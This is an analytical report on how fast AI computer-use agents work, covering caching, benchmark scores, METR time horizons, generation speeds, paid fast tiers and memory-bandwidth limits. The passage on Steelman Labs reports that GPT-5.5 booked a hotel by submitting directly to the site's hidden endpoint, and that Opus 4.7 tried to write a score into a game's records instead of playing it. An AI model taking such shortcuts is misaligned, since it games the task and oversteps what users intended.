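Caching doesn't stop the history from growing, and a model can accept only so much input. Anthropic estimates that well under 100 screenshots, along with the accompanying text, fill a 200,000-token limit. Deleting the oldest screenshot whenever a new one arrives makes room, but it also changes the early part of the request at every step, so the cache stops working when the history is longest.

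Anthropic suggests deleting old screenshots in batches instead. The harness waits until more than 28 screenshots have built up, replaces the oldest 25 with a short note, and leaves the history alone until the next batch. The model then reprocesses the changed part once per batch rather than at every step.

For longer tasks, developers use compaction, in which a model summarises the history and the agent continues with only the summary and a few recent screenshots. Anthropic recommends doing this at around 150,000 tokens. The summary could leave out something important, so Anthropic's template requires it to include the user's instructions word for word and a list of approaches that have already failed. Without that list, the agent could repeat the same mistakes, which would add steps.

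Compaction also discards the cached work on everything it replaces, and OpenAI describes compaction and caching as "inherently at odds". Whether compaction saves any time depends on how well the cache was working. At 50 tokens per second, a 1,000-token summary would take 20 seconds to write. On Sol's curve, an uncached call takes 2.6 seconds at 150,000 tokens and 0.7 seconds at 10,000, so cutting the context from 150,000 tokens to 10,000 would make up the 20 seconds after about 11 steps. If the cache was already saving most of the 2.6 seconds, compaction would save little on each step, and the task may well end before those savings reach 20 seconds.

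Compacting is still useful because a shorter history costs less and fits within the model's limit. It may also save time indirectly, since OpenAI says that an overfull history distracts the model and prompts unnecessary reasoning. For this reason, OpenAI's harness limits each tool result to 10,000 tokens by default.

### Reading or writing?

Abhyankar and colleagues concluded that reading took up most of the time in planning and reflection calls. They linked steps of 20 to 30 seconds to a typical 10,000 to 15,000 tokens of uncached input. Epoch AI's measurements seem inconsistent with that conclusion. If Sol's curve holds for short inputs, the model would read 15,000 tokens and start its answer in about 0.8 seconds, so even several such calls per step would add only a few seconds. Either the services of 2025 read far more slowly, or writing took up more of those steps than the researchers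 thought.

Newer timings suggest that the model's calls are slow mainly because of the text it writes. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, timed Agent S3, the successor to Agent S2, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Writing out checks, analysis and plans took 51.9 per cent of the time, locating targets on the screen 16.2 per cent, and processing the input only 8.7 per cent.

The balance was similar on a phone. *PastForward* (2026) timed an agent whose model ran directly on a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra. Over 17 tasks in four apps, an average step took 11.1 seconds: 2.6 seconds reading, 6 seconds writing and 2.5 seconds between the action and the new screen. In both tests, the agent spent more than twice as long writing as reading, but neither test covers the large commercial models, which may divide their time differently.

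Much of that writing may be unnecessary, at least on simple tasks. Chen and Wang built Chronotope, a controller that omits Agent S3's long reflections and separate calls for locating targets, and keeps its history compact. With the same 27-billion-parameter model, it cut the median response time by 85.5 per cent, to about a seventh. The five tasks were short, such as clicking a notification before it disappeared or hitting a moving balloon, and needed little planning. On an expense claim that takes a person over an hour, some of the omitted reflections would probably catch errors that take longer to fix than the reflections take to write.

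## How quickly has agents' ability to use computers grown?

In a little over two years, agents went from completing just over one in ten short desktop tasks to completing nine in ten. They still fail most jobs that would take a person an hour or more, though they are improving quickly at those too. Both trends affect how long people wait, but they don't always shorten the wait.

### Scores on OSWorld

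When Xie and colleagues released *OSWorld* in April 2024, the best agent they tested completed 12.2 per cent of the tasks. The students tested for comparison completed 72.4 per cent.

| When | Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best agent at launch | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | 32.6% |
| July 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% |
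| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 85.4% |
| August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% |

The 2026 dates are when the scores were listed, so the models may be a little older. The October 2024 score comes from LLM Stats' *OSWorld Extended*, and Operator's comes from Steel.dev, another site that collects results. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* covers February and May 2026, and R&D World (2026) covers June. The CoACT-1 score comes from *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), for which XLANG Lab, the Hong Kong group behind OSWorld, reran many agents itself. The last row comes from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the lab's official results.

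These lists sometimes give different scores for the same model. Wizwand lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.5 per cent, while The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists it at 78.4. Agents passed the human reference some time in the first five months of 2026, but the scores are too inconsistent to show which model did so first.

Some of the jump in mid-2025 came from repairs to the test. XLANG Lab fixed about 300 reported faults, including websites that had changed or blocked automated visitors and checks that rejected correct work. In one task, an agent had to double-space two paragraphs and could fail because of the spacing of the empty line between them. Agents also scored higher when they were allowed more steps. OpenAI's o3 scored between 9.1 and 23.0 per cent depending on its step limit, so a higher score could simply be the result of a longer run.

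Passing the human reference is a modest achievement, because the students didn't know the software and the tasks are small. Epoch AI reviewed every task when the best agents were scoring almost 70 per cent. The median task takes six actions (one example is filling the background of an open image with green), and only about 12 per cent take more than 20. About one task in ten has a serious error, so a score of 90 per cent leaves little room for the test to show further progress. The highest possible score isn't exactly 90 per cent, because some of those errors let wrong work pass.

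Epoch AI also found that an agent could do about 15 per cent of the tasks entirely in a terminal, a window for typed commands, and could replace much of the clicking in another 30 per cent with short programs. A rising score might therefore reflect better programming more than better use of a mouse. But better programming can't be the whole explanation, since Yutori lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 per cent among the agents with no special channel for running code. Fable 5 could still open a terminal, but only by clicking and typing.

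### A longer and harder test

By the spring of 2026, a score above 80 per cent on OSWorld did little to show whether an agent could complete a real job. Yuan and colleagues built *OSWorld 2.0* to test this, and XLANG Lab announced it on 26 June 2026. Its 108 tasks run on a desktop with private copies of 31 websites, such as email, banking and team chat, so the pages don't change between tests. The sites' records all belong to one consistent user, whose details the agent may have to find in an old form. Some tasks change partway through, like the expense claim, and others have incomplete instructions, so the agent has to ask a simulated user.

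With maximum reasoning effort and one action per step, Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original test. A tool call is a single command, such as a click or a line typed into the terminal. When Yuan and colleagues let the same model batch its actions, it made 597 calls in 161 steps, while GPT-5.5 made 150.

With maximum reasoning and batched actions, Claude Opus 4.8 did best at launch, at 20.6 per cent full completion and a partial score of 54.8 per cent. The gap is so wide because an average task has about 27 checkpoints. If an agent passed each checkpoint independently with probability p, it would complete a 27-checkpoint task with probability

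p²⁷

If an agent had the same independent chance of passing each checkpoint, it would have to pass 97.5 per cent of them to finish half its tasks. At Opus 4.8's pass rate of 54.8 per cent, it would almost never finish one. Opus 4.8 finished a fifth of its tasks, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in some tasks while it got others entirely right.

Agents forgot conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. Few of the failures came from not knowing how to click. Each model spent less than 7 per cent of its effort finding and fixing its own errors.

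*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) is another attempt at a harder test. Its tasks have an average of 9.2 subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 per cent on it, compared with 83.4 on OSWorld. It also occasionally carried on after meeting every subgoal, sometimes for more than 50 irrelevant steps, which would have kept a user waiting after the job was done.

### Results since the launch

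Steel.dev collects the later OSWorld 2.0 results. Snorkel AI and Simular, which ran some of them, both helped to create the benchmark.

| Agent | Who ran it | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yuan and colleagues | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Simular Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
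| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, tasks that work offline | – | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, changed tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The ranking depends on the measure. Simular's agent is six points ahead of Meta's on partial score but finishes fewer tasks.

Fable 5.1's lead in full completion is mostly due to the changed conditions. According to Vellum, Opus 5 also scored higher in Anthropic's September comparison (39.6 per cent) than in Snorkel AI's measurement (31.4 per cent). The different set-up therefore seems to account for about eight points of the lead, and the newer model for about two. On the regular tasks, the best full-completion rate has risen from about a fifth to just under a third.

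The newest figures come from a later version of the test, OSWorld 2.1, and are partial scores only. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 89.3 per cent for that model and 87.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. The same table gives GPT-6 Astra 79.5 per cent, seven points more than OpenAI reported for it on version 2.0, so some of the apparent progress between the two versions again comes from the change in the test. But Fable 5.2 scores nearly ten points higher than Astra on the same version, and that gap is harder to attribute to the test.

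### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the jobs a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. If t is the expert's time and h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, the curve behind the estimate has the form

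probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

When t equals h, the probability is one half. The constant β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon at 50 per cent reliability would have a one-hour horizon at 80 per cent.

This calculation uses only human completion times. As a review on the blog emptysqua.re explains, METR averaged the times of the people who succeeded at each task and gave the models no time limit. A model with a 12-hour horizon might take ten minutes or two days to finish a task that takes people 12 hours, and its horizon would be the same. Charts of the time horizon therefore don't measure how fast an agent works, though they often appear in arguments about how fast AI is.

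The horizon has grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached roughly 16 hours, the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

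METR (2026) estimated that agents' time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggested that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. The recent rate is uncertain because the estimate for Opus 4.6 ranges from 5 to 66 hours. If the 3-hour estimate for GPT-5 is right, the horizon doubled every 1.3 to 8 months in the half-year between the two models. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and estimated the times for the rest.

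*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions include much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential. But when the models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

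A tenfold increase on this scale is also harder at some points than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are nearly the same difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizon may also be far shorter outside the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) cites OpenAI's data on its staff's use of AI, in which the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

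For computer use, the bigger problem is that METR's tasks are mostly programming and research. Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to the model with the 12-hour horizon, completed fewer than a quarter of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that would take a person under 45 minutes, so its 50 per cent horizon on those tasks must have been well below 45 minutes. Yuan and colleagues chose difficult tasks and graded them strictly, but the gap between the two horizons is still very large, which makes METR's figure a poor guide to how long an office job an agent can be left with.

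### The Remote Labor Index

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent they tested did so on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 at high effort, compared with 21.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

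About 60 per cent of the gain since October 2025 came from a single update. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9 per cent, and Fable 5.2 came out two or three months later. A trend line through scores like these would have missed that jump and might overshoot the next one. The index covers whole projects, which can involve a lot of programming and file editing, so it is better evidence of agents' ability to take on longer work than of their skill at using a screen.

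### Is computer use solved?

Furze (2026) argued in September, in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had solved computer use "for the most part". Furze, a consultant and author, was already using a Claude browser extension to manage parts of a website, update course materials and do business admin.

Two months earlier, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) had argued that agents were so slow, expensive and unreliable that it was easier to do the work yourself. The company has a commercial reason to say that large general models can't do the job, because it is developing its own computer-use model, in which a separate fast component controls the mouse and keyboard.

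Newer models have overtaken one of its two main figures, the 20.6 per cent completion rate on OSWorld 2.0. The other is a best result of 26.2 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that model scored 59.3 per cent on the same exam, but this may be a different measure. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) says OpenAI's November comparison used partial credit. If the 59.3 per cent score also includes partial credit, it doesn't show that the 26.2 per cent figure is out of date.

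Steelman Labs also called larger models and more tokens a "dead end", but general models have since raised the completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 by about half.

Its complaint about how agents get their results is more convincing. Asked to book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the address where the site sends bookings and submitted one directly. In another task, Opus 4.7 was supposed to play a game but instead tried to write a score of 150 into the game's records. Steelman Labs argues that agents use these workarounds because they are bad at controls that people use without thinking, and the agents' trouble with resizing table columns in Guan and colleagues' test partly supports this. A workaround can save a lot of time in a spreadsheet with hundreds of cells, but probably not when an agent has to work out a website's internals to avoid pressing one button.

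Agents are getting better at finding things on the screen. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate an item in a screenshot, OpenAI reports 92.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But screenshots are static, and only 6 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have a screen that changes continuously while the agent decides what to do. A high score on either test is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle a moving screen.

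Furze is right about short, routine jobs with someone around to notice a mistake. But "far from solved" still better describes unsupervised jobs of an hour or more, because agents left 58 per cent of such tasks incomplete even in the most favourable published run.

### Better agents, shorter and longer waits

A more capable agent can shorten a wait without running any faster. Suppose each attempt takes t minutes and succeeds with probability q, and the user starts again after every failure. The expected wait is then

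t ÷ q

Raising q from 20.6 to 31.4 per cent cuts the expected number of attempts from 4.9 to 3.2, which shortens the wait by a third. This estimate is too optimistic for real tasks, because an agent that fails a job once is likely to fail it again, and the user has to notice the failure before trying again. Still, the gain is comparable to that from generating text ten times faster in the 20-step example at the start.

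Newer models can also be both better and faster. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes. Aggarwal and colleagues timed Astra at about 14 to 21 minutes on a different selection of tasks, so the ratio between OpenAI's two times is more useful than the exact minutes.

As agents improve, people give them bigger jobs. Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in late 2025 Anthropic said Claude had worked alone on a chat app for more than 30 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that a year later, an Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design an operating system. It coordinated over 1,000 other agents for eight days and produced an operating system that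 starts up on a laptop. Both are showcase programming projects rather than ordinary computer use, but Furze's habits have shifted in the same direction. Furze keeps Claude running on a computer with no screen and sends it instructions from a phone, so the agent hardly needs to keep pace with anyone.

The wait for the longest job that someone would hand over is

W = r × H

where H is the time a person would need and r is the agent's time divided by the person's. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI's 40 minutes per task makes r about 0.42 for GPT-6 Astra, although Aggarwal and colleagues' time at high effort makes it only 0.16. At 0.42, a one-hour job takes about 25 minutes and a 16-hour job more than six and a half hours. If H doubles every seven months, r has to halve every seven months just to keep W the same. People could therefore spend longer waiting for agents even while every individual task gets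 faster, and any date for near-real-time computer use has to refer to a task of fixed length.

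## How much faster do models generate text than they did?

At the standard price, leading models generate text only modestly faster than they did. Most of those on sale in 2026 write 45 to 110 tokens per second, compared with 33 for a leading model of late 2023. Customers who pay extra have seen the large gains. In February 2026, Anthropic began selling its best model at 2.5 times the standard speed, and by August OpenAI was previewing a tier up to 14 times faster.

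### Faster than anyone reads

When people used language models mainly as chatbots, about 10 tokens per second seemed fast enough, because that is about 450 words per minute and most adults read at roughly 240.

Every token an agent writes delays its next action, and nobody has to read its reasoning before it clicks, so reading speed is the wrong standard for it. The table shows how long the hypothetical agent from the first section would spend writing at each step if it is terse (150 tokens) or reasons at length (750 tokens).

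| Generation speed | 150 tokens | 750 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens per second (the old chatbot standard) | 15 s | 75 s |
| 50 (typical of GPT-6 Astra at the standard price) | 3 s | 15 s |
| 84 (median for GPT-6 Astra in Fast mode) | 1.8 s | 8.9 s |
| 300 (peak for GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast) | 0.5 s | 2.5 s |
| 750 (peak for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast) | 0.2 s | 1 s |

Increasing generation speed from 50 to 300 tokens per second saves the terse agent 2.5 seconds per step, and increasing it further to 750 saves only another 0.3. That second increase still saves the agent that reasons at length 1.5 seconds per step.

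### Standard speeds

Most published speeds come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services and normally times each current model every six hours. Other sites republish its results. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) lists the speed of GPT-4 Turbo, and Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 (Non-reasoning)* lists that of GPT-5.2. Two DeepLearning.AI articles, *Gemini Takes the Lead* and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, give the speeds of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the speed of Fable 5.1.

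| Model | Released | Standard speed, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 33 (in June 2026) |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | December 2025 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | early 2026 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 5 | mid-2026 | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 45–54 in most readings |

The newest Claude, Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, is probably a little faster than its predecessor. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that it is up to 30 per cent faster, which would be at most 81 tokens per second. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls Fable 5.1 slow and the new model substantially faster.

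For its latest models, Google advertises how fast they complete tasks instead of how fast they generate text. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, Google says Neon completes tasks about three times faster than Gemini 4 Carbon, its model for the hardest projects. Neon needs fewer tokens per task, so part of that gain may come from generating less text rather than generating it faster.

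Generation speed rose by roughly 15 per cent a year between GPT-4 Turbo, at 33 tokens per second, and Astra, at about 50. The rise is about 35 per cent a year if the endpoint is instead Fable 5.2's best case of 81 tokens per second. Both estimates are shaky because they start from a single old model, which Artificial Analysis timed more than two years after its release.

The measurements also vary widely. An early Artificial Analysis listing has Astra at 50 to 54 tokens per second, while a Korean-language listing has it at 71 and a Japanese-language listing at 37. After OpenAI replaced the model in November, Artificial Analysis listed it at 45 to 49. Since the same model was nearly twice as fast in one reading as in another, a gap of 10 tokens per second between two models is little evidence that one is faster.

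Reasoning effort hardly affects generation speed. In the latest of those readings, Astra generated 49 tokens per second at low effort and 45 at maximum. Its time per test task still rose from 3.1 minutes to 19.2, largely because it generated about five times as much text.

The speeds OpenAI promises its business customers vary less than these readings. *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a minimum speed for the median request in a tier that costs more than the standard one. The minimum is 80 tokens per second for GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025), 50 for the main models from GPT-5 (2025) to GPT-5.5, and 80 again for GPT-5.6 Sol. On this measure, OpenAI's flagship models are no faster than they were in 2024.

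But a promised minimum can be far below the real speed. OpenAI guarantees 50 tokens per second for GPT-5 Codex, a coding model from 2025, while MEO Advisors listed it at 195 in June 2026. The model was old by then, and may have been faster because fewer customers were sharing its machines.

### Where the improvement went

Standard speeds have risen much more slowly than the industry's total output. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* finds that global capacity for running models more than triples each year.

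But these trends are in total output rather than generation speed. A company with better chips can generate text faster for each user, serve more users, or run a larger model at the old speed. Standard speeds have stayed nearly flat, which suggests that companies have mostly used the improvement to serve more users and run larger models. OpenAI says demand is growing faster than capacity, and part of its work on GPT-5.6 was to get more output from the same hardware.

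It is harder to tell how much the models have grown, because the leading companies rarely publish model sizes. In The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, says Anthropic's staff described Fable 5's class as the largest and most capable in the range. The programmer Simon Willison says in the same article that the model felt "big", partly because of its speed. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* places Neon just behind "larger, slower models" on one ranking.

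Size can't be the only factor in speed, however. Fable 5.1 belongs to Anthropic's largest class, but Artificial Analysis timed it at 62 tokens per second, while DeepLearning.AI gives 53 for the cheaper Opus 5. A company can run a large model quickly by using more hardware for each customer and charging more.

Speeds have improved more for anyone who doesn't need the largest model. MEO Advisors lists Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, at 222 tokens per second, about twice the speed of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, tied with Astra at its xhigh setting in Aggarwal and colleagues' OSWorld tests. If 3.8 Flash generates text about as fast as 3.5 Flash, it produces tokens roughly four times as fast as Astra. Yet the two agents took the same time per task, so in that case 3.8 Flash must have used more tokens or steps, or had longer delays outside text generation.

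### The fastest tier on sale

Very fast models existed before 2026, but they were generally small or specialised. Willison noted on 1 August 2025 that companies had begun selling speed as a main feature, citing new monthly plans from the chip maker Cerebras. Later that year, AllMind AI's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is now the fastest proprietary model* reported a measured speed of 887 tokens per second for Google's smallest model. Willison also recorded that Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of programming software, released their own fast coding models on the same day.

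OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model, continued this approach in early 2026. It ran on Cerebras chips at more than 1,000 tokens per second, about 15 times the normal speed, according to DataFunTalk's *OpenAI's Rapid Sprint*. By June, Inception's Mercury 2 had a measured median of 1,075 tokens per second. Users could get 20 times Astra's speed only by accepting a weaker model.

Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 sped up the company's best model. Willison reported on 7 February 2026 that Anthropic's teams had been using a version 2.5 times faster than the standard one, and that the company was making it available to customers as an experiment.

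| Date | Fast tier | Gain over standard | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 2.5 times | – |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark (smaller model) | about 15 times | over 1,000 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | – | about 150 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast (limited preview) | up to 14 times | up to 750 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | up to 8 times | up to 300 |
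| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | up to 2.5 times | about 200 at most |

The speed for Opus 4.8 comes from *The Sol Also Rises*, a newsletter article on the GPT-5.6 launch, which puts the fast mode of OpenAI's Codex at about 100 tokens per second. The figure for Fable 5.2 is an estimate, calculated as 2.5 times its best standard speed of 81 tokens per second.

On 13 August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced the largest jump in speed for a flagship model. GPT-5.6 Sol would write up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras chips. Cerebras (2026) stresses that this is the same Sol, not a smaller model with a similar name. The new top speed was five times that of Opus 4.8's fast mode, which had been the fastest leading model about two months earlier. But OpenAI gave access only to selected customers.

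OpenAI's next fast tier, GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, was slower but easier to get. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), a post for the chip maker NVIDIA, reports a speedup of up to eight times over standard Astra. *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast服务层级* (DoNews, 2026), a machine-written news item, reports a peak of 300 tokens per second. That is less than half of Sol's peak, although Astra is the stronger model. OpenAI opened the tier to everyone who uses Astra through its developer service, so by October any developer willing to pay could use a leading model at several times the standard speed.

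In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, which would take less time to generate at any speed.

### Peak speeds and typical speeds

Nearly every speed given for a fast tier is an "up to" figure, which describes the best case, while the standard speeds in the earlier table were measured. Dividing a fast-tier speed by a standard one therefore overstates the speedup a customer should expect.

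OpenAI advertises that its Fast mode, which sits between Standard and Ultrafast, runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed. OpenAI's figures for Ultrafast imply a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second (750 divided by 14), so Fast mode should peak at around 134 tokens per second, but the company guarantees only 80, or about 1.5 times the standard speed.

Measurements of Astra suggest a similar shortfall. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* reports a median of 84 tokens per second across live requests that developers send through Vercel's service. Standard Astra generates about 50, so the fast version is about 1.7 times as fast. The two figures come from different companies using different requests, so the ratio is approximate, but it's well short of 2.5.

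A speedup can also look larger only because the standard service was slower to begin with. DoNews gives Astra Ultrafast's gain as up to eight times in Codex and up to six times through the developer service. If both peak at 300 tokens per second, the standard speed would be about 38 tokens per second in Codex and 50 through the developer service.

The hypothetical agent needs about 300 tokens per second to work at the action level. Astra Ultrafast reaches that speed only at its peak, so on a typical request the agent would probably miss the limit even if everything else were fast enough.

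### Faster tokens and finished work

The best available evidence on how much sooner a faster model finishes its work comes from Cerebras, the chip supplier. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) compares standard Sol with Sol Ultrafast on GDPval, a test made up of professional tasks, with both running in Codex at medium reasoning effort. Ultrafast finished 5.6 times faster, with no loss of quality. Cerebras has an interest in reporting a high number, but the comparison is fairer than most because the model and harness were the same in both runs.

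Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what happened to the rest of the gain. If writing became 14 times faster and nothing else changed, then the share of the original time spent on writing, p, satisfies

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ 14) = 5.6

which makes p about 0.88. The other 12 per cent of the original time, which includes reading the input and running tools, would now account for about 65 per cent of what remains. Instantaneous writing would raise the overall gain only from 5.6 to 8.7.

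The fourteenfold speedup is a peak figure, however. If writing sped up only eightfold in practice, it must have taken up about 94 per cent of the original time, and it would account for more of the remaining delay. The single ratio that Cerebras gives is consistent with both cases.

Cerebras also compared Sol Ultrafast with Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes and Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, a sevenfold difference, while their output speeds differ elevenfold. This result is weaker evidence of generation speed than the GDPval one, because the two models may have written different amounts before answering, and each ran in its own company's harness.

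Even a 5.6-fold gain can change how someone works. Jeffrey Wang, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Cerebras, says some tasks that used to take a couple of minutes now finish before there is time to switch to something else. At 5.6 times the speed, a two-minute task would take about 21 seconds. That is still about twice Nielsen's ten-second limit, but Wang's experience fits the broader definition of near-real-time.

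Computer use would probably speed up less than GDPval tasks did. Generating text took about 52 per cent of the time in Chen and Wang's timings of Agent S3. If that part became 14 times faster and the rest stayed the same, the agent would be only 1.9 times faster overall. The gain would be larger if the fast tier also sped up the separate model calls that locate targets on the screen.

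## What makes text generation faster, and what does the speed cost?

A chip running a language model spends far more time loading the model from memory than calculating with it. Several techniques shorten that delay, but most tie up more hardware for each customer, and companies charge roughly in proportion to the speed. At current prices, the fastest tiers are poor value for an agent that writes only a sentence before each click, but better value for one that reasons at length.

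### Why writing is slow

A model consists of billions of numbers called weights. To write a token, the chip has to use all the weights that token needs. Its processing cores can hold only a tiny part of them at once, so the chip loads the rest from separate memory beside the cores, and does so again for each token. One pass over the weights can process thousands of tokens when the model reads a prompt, but produces only one when it writes.

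Speed therefore has a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, puts it at 3.3 terabytes per second for the H100, an AI chip from NVIDIA. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each. An H100 would have to fetch 140 gigabytes per token, which takes 42 milliseconds, so it couldn't write more than 24 tokens per second. The arithmetic would take only about 0.14 milliseconds. (One H100 holds just 80 gigabytes, so in practice the model needs at least two.)

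Newer machines have a much higher ceiling. In May 2026, Epoch AI did a similar calculation for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. The rack can fetch 576 terabytes per second, so a pass takes 0.87 milliseconds and the ceiling is about 1,150 tokens per second. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, was serving it at around 35 tokens per second.

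Part of that gap is inefficiency. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 test runs of the previous Kimi model and found that the chips achieved only 30 per cent of their bandwidth, and that every pass had a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds for things like communication and scheduling. Correcting for both lowers the calculated speed from 1,150 tokens per second to about 127. Much of the remaining gap probably exists because Moonshot shares its machines among many customers.

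### Fewer users per chip

A chip can use each set of weights it fetches to generate tokens for many people before it fetches the next set. Engineers call the group of requests a batch. On Erdil's figures, an H100 could generate text for about 300 people in the time it takes to do so for one, because the arithmetic takes less time than the fetching until the batch reaches about that size.

A company can speed up its service by making the batch smaller, but the gain is modest. The table applies Epoch AI's idealised formula for the Kimi rack, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and without the two corrections.

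| Users sharing the rack | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 1,740 | 380 | 667,000 |

With 100 users instead of 870, each user gets text about 40 per cent faster, but each token costs six times as much because the rack produces much less in total. Above 870 users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and adding more users only slows everyone down.

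Agents' long histories make sharing harder. For every new token, the chip also has to fetch the cached calculations that save the model from reprocessing the history. For Kimi, these take up about 280 megabytes per user at 8,500 tokens and about 4 gigabytes at 128,000. About 120 users with histories of 128,000 tokens would double the amount the rack has to fetch on every pass.

### More chips per model

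A company can also split the weights among more chips, so each chip fetches only a share of them. Erdil discusses a 2022 argument by Steinhardt that suggests this should work very well.

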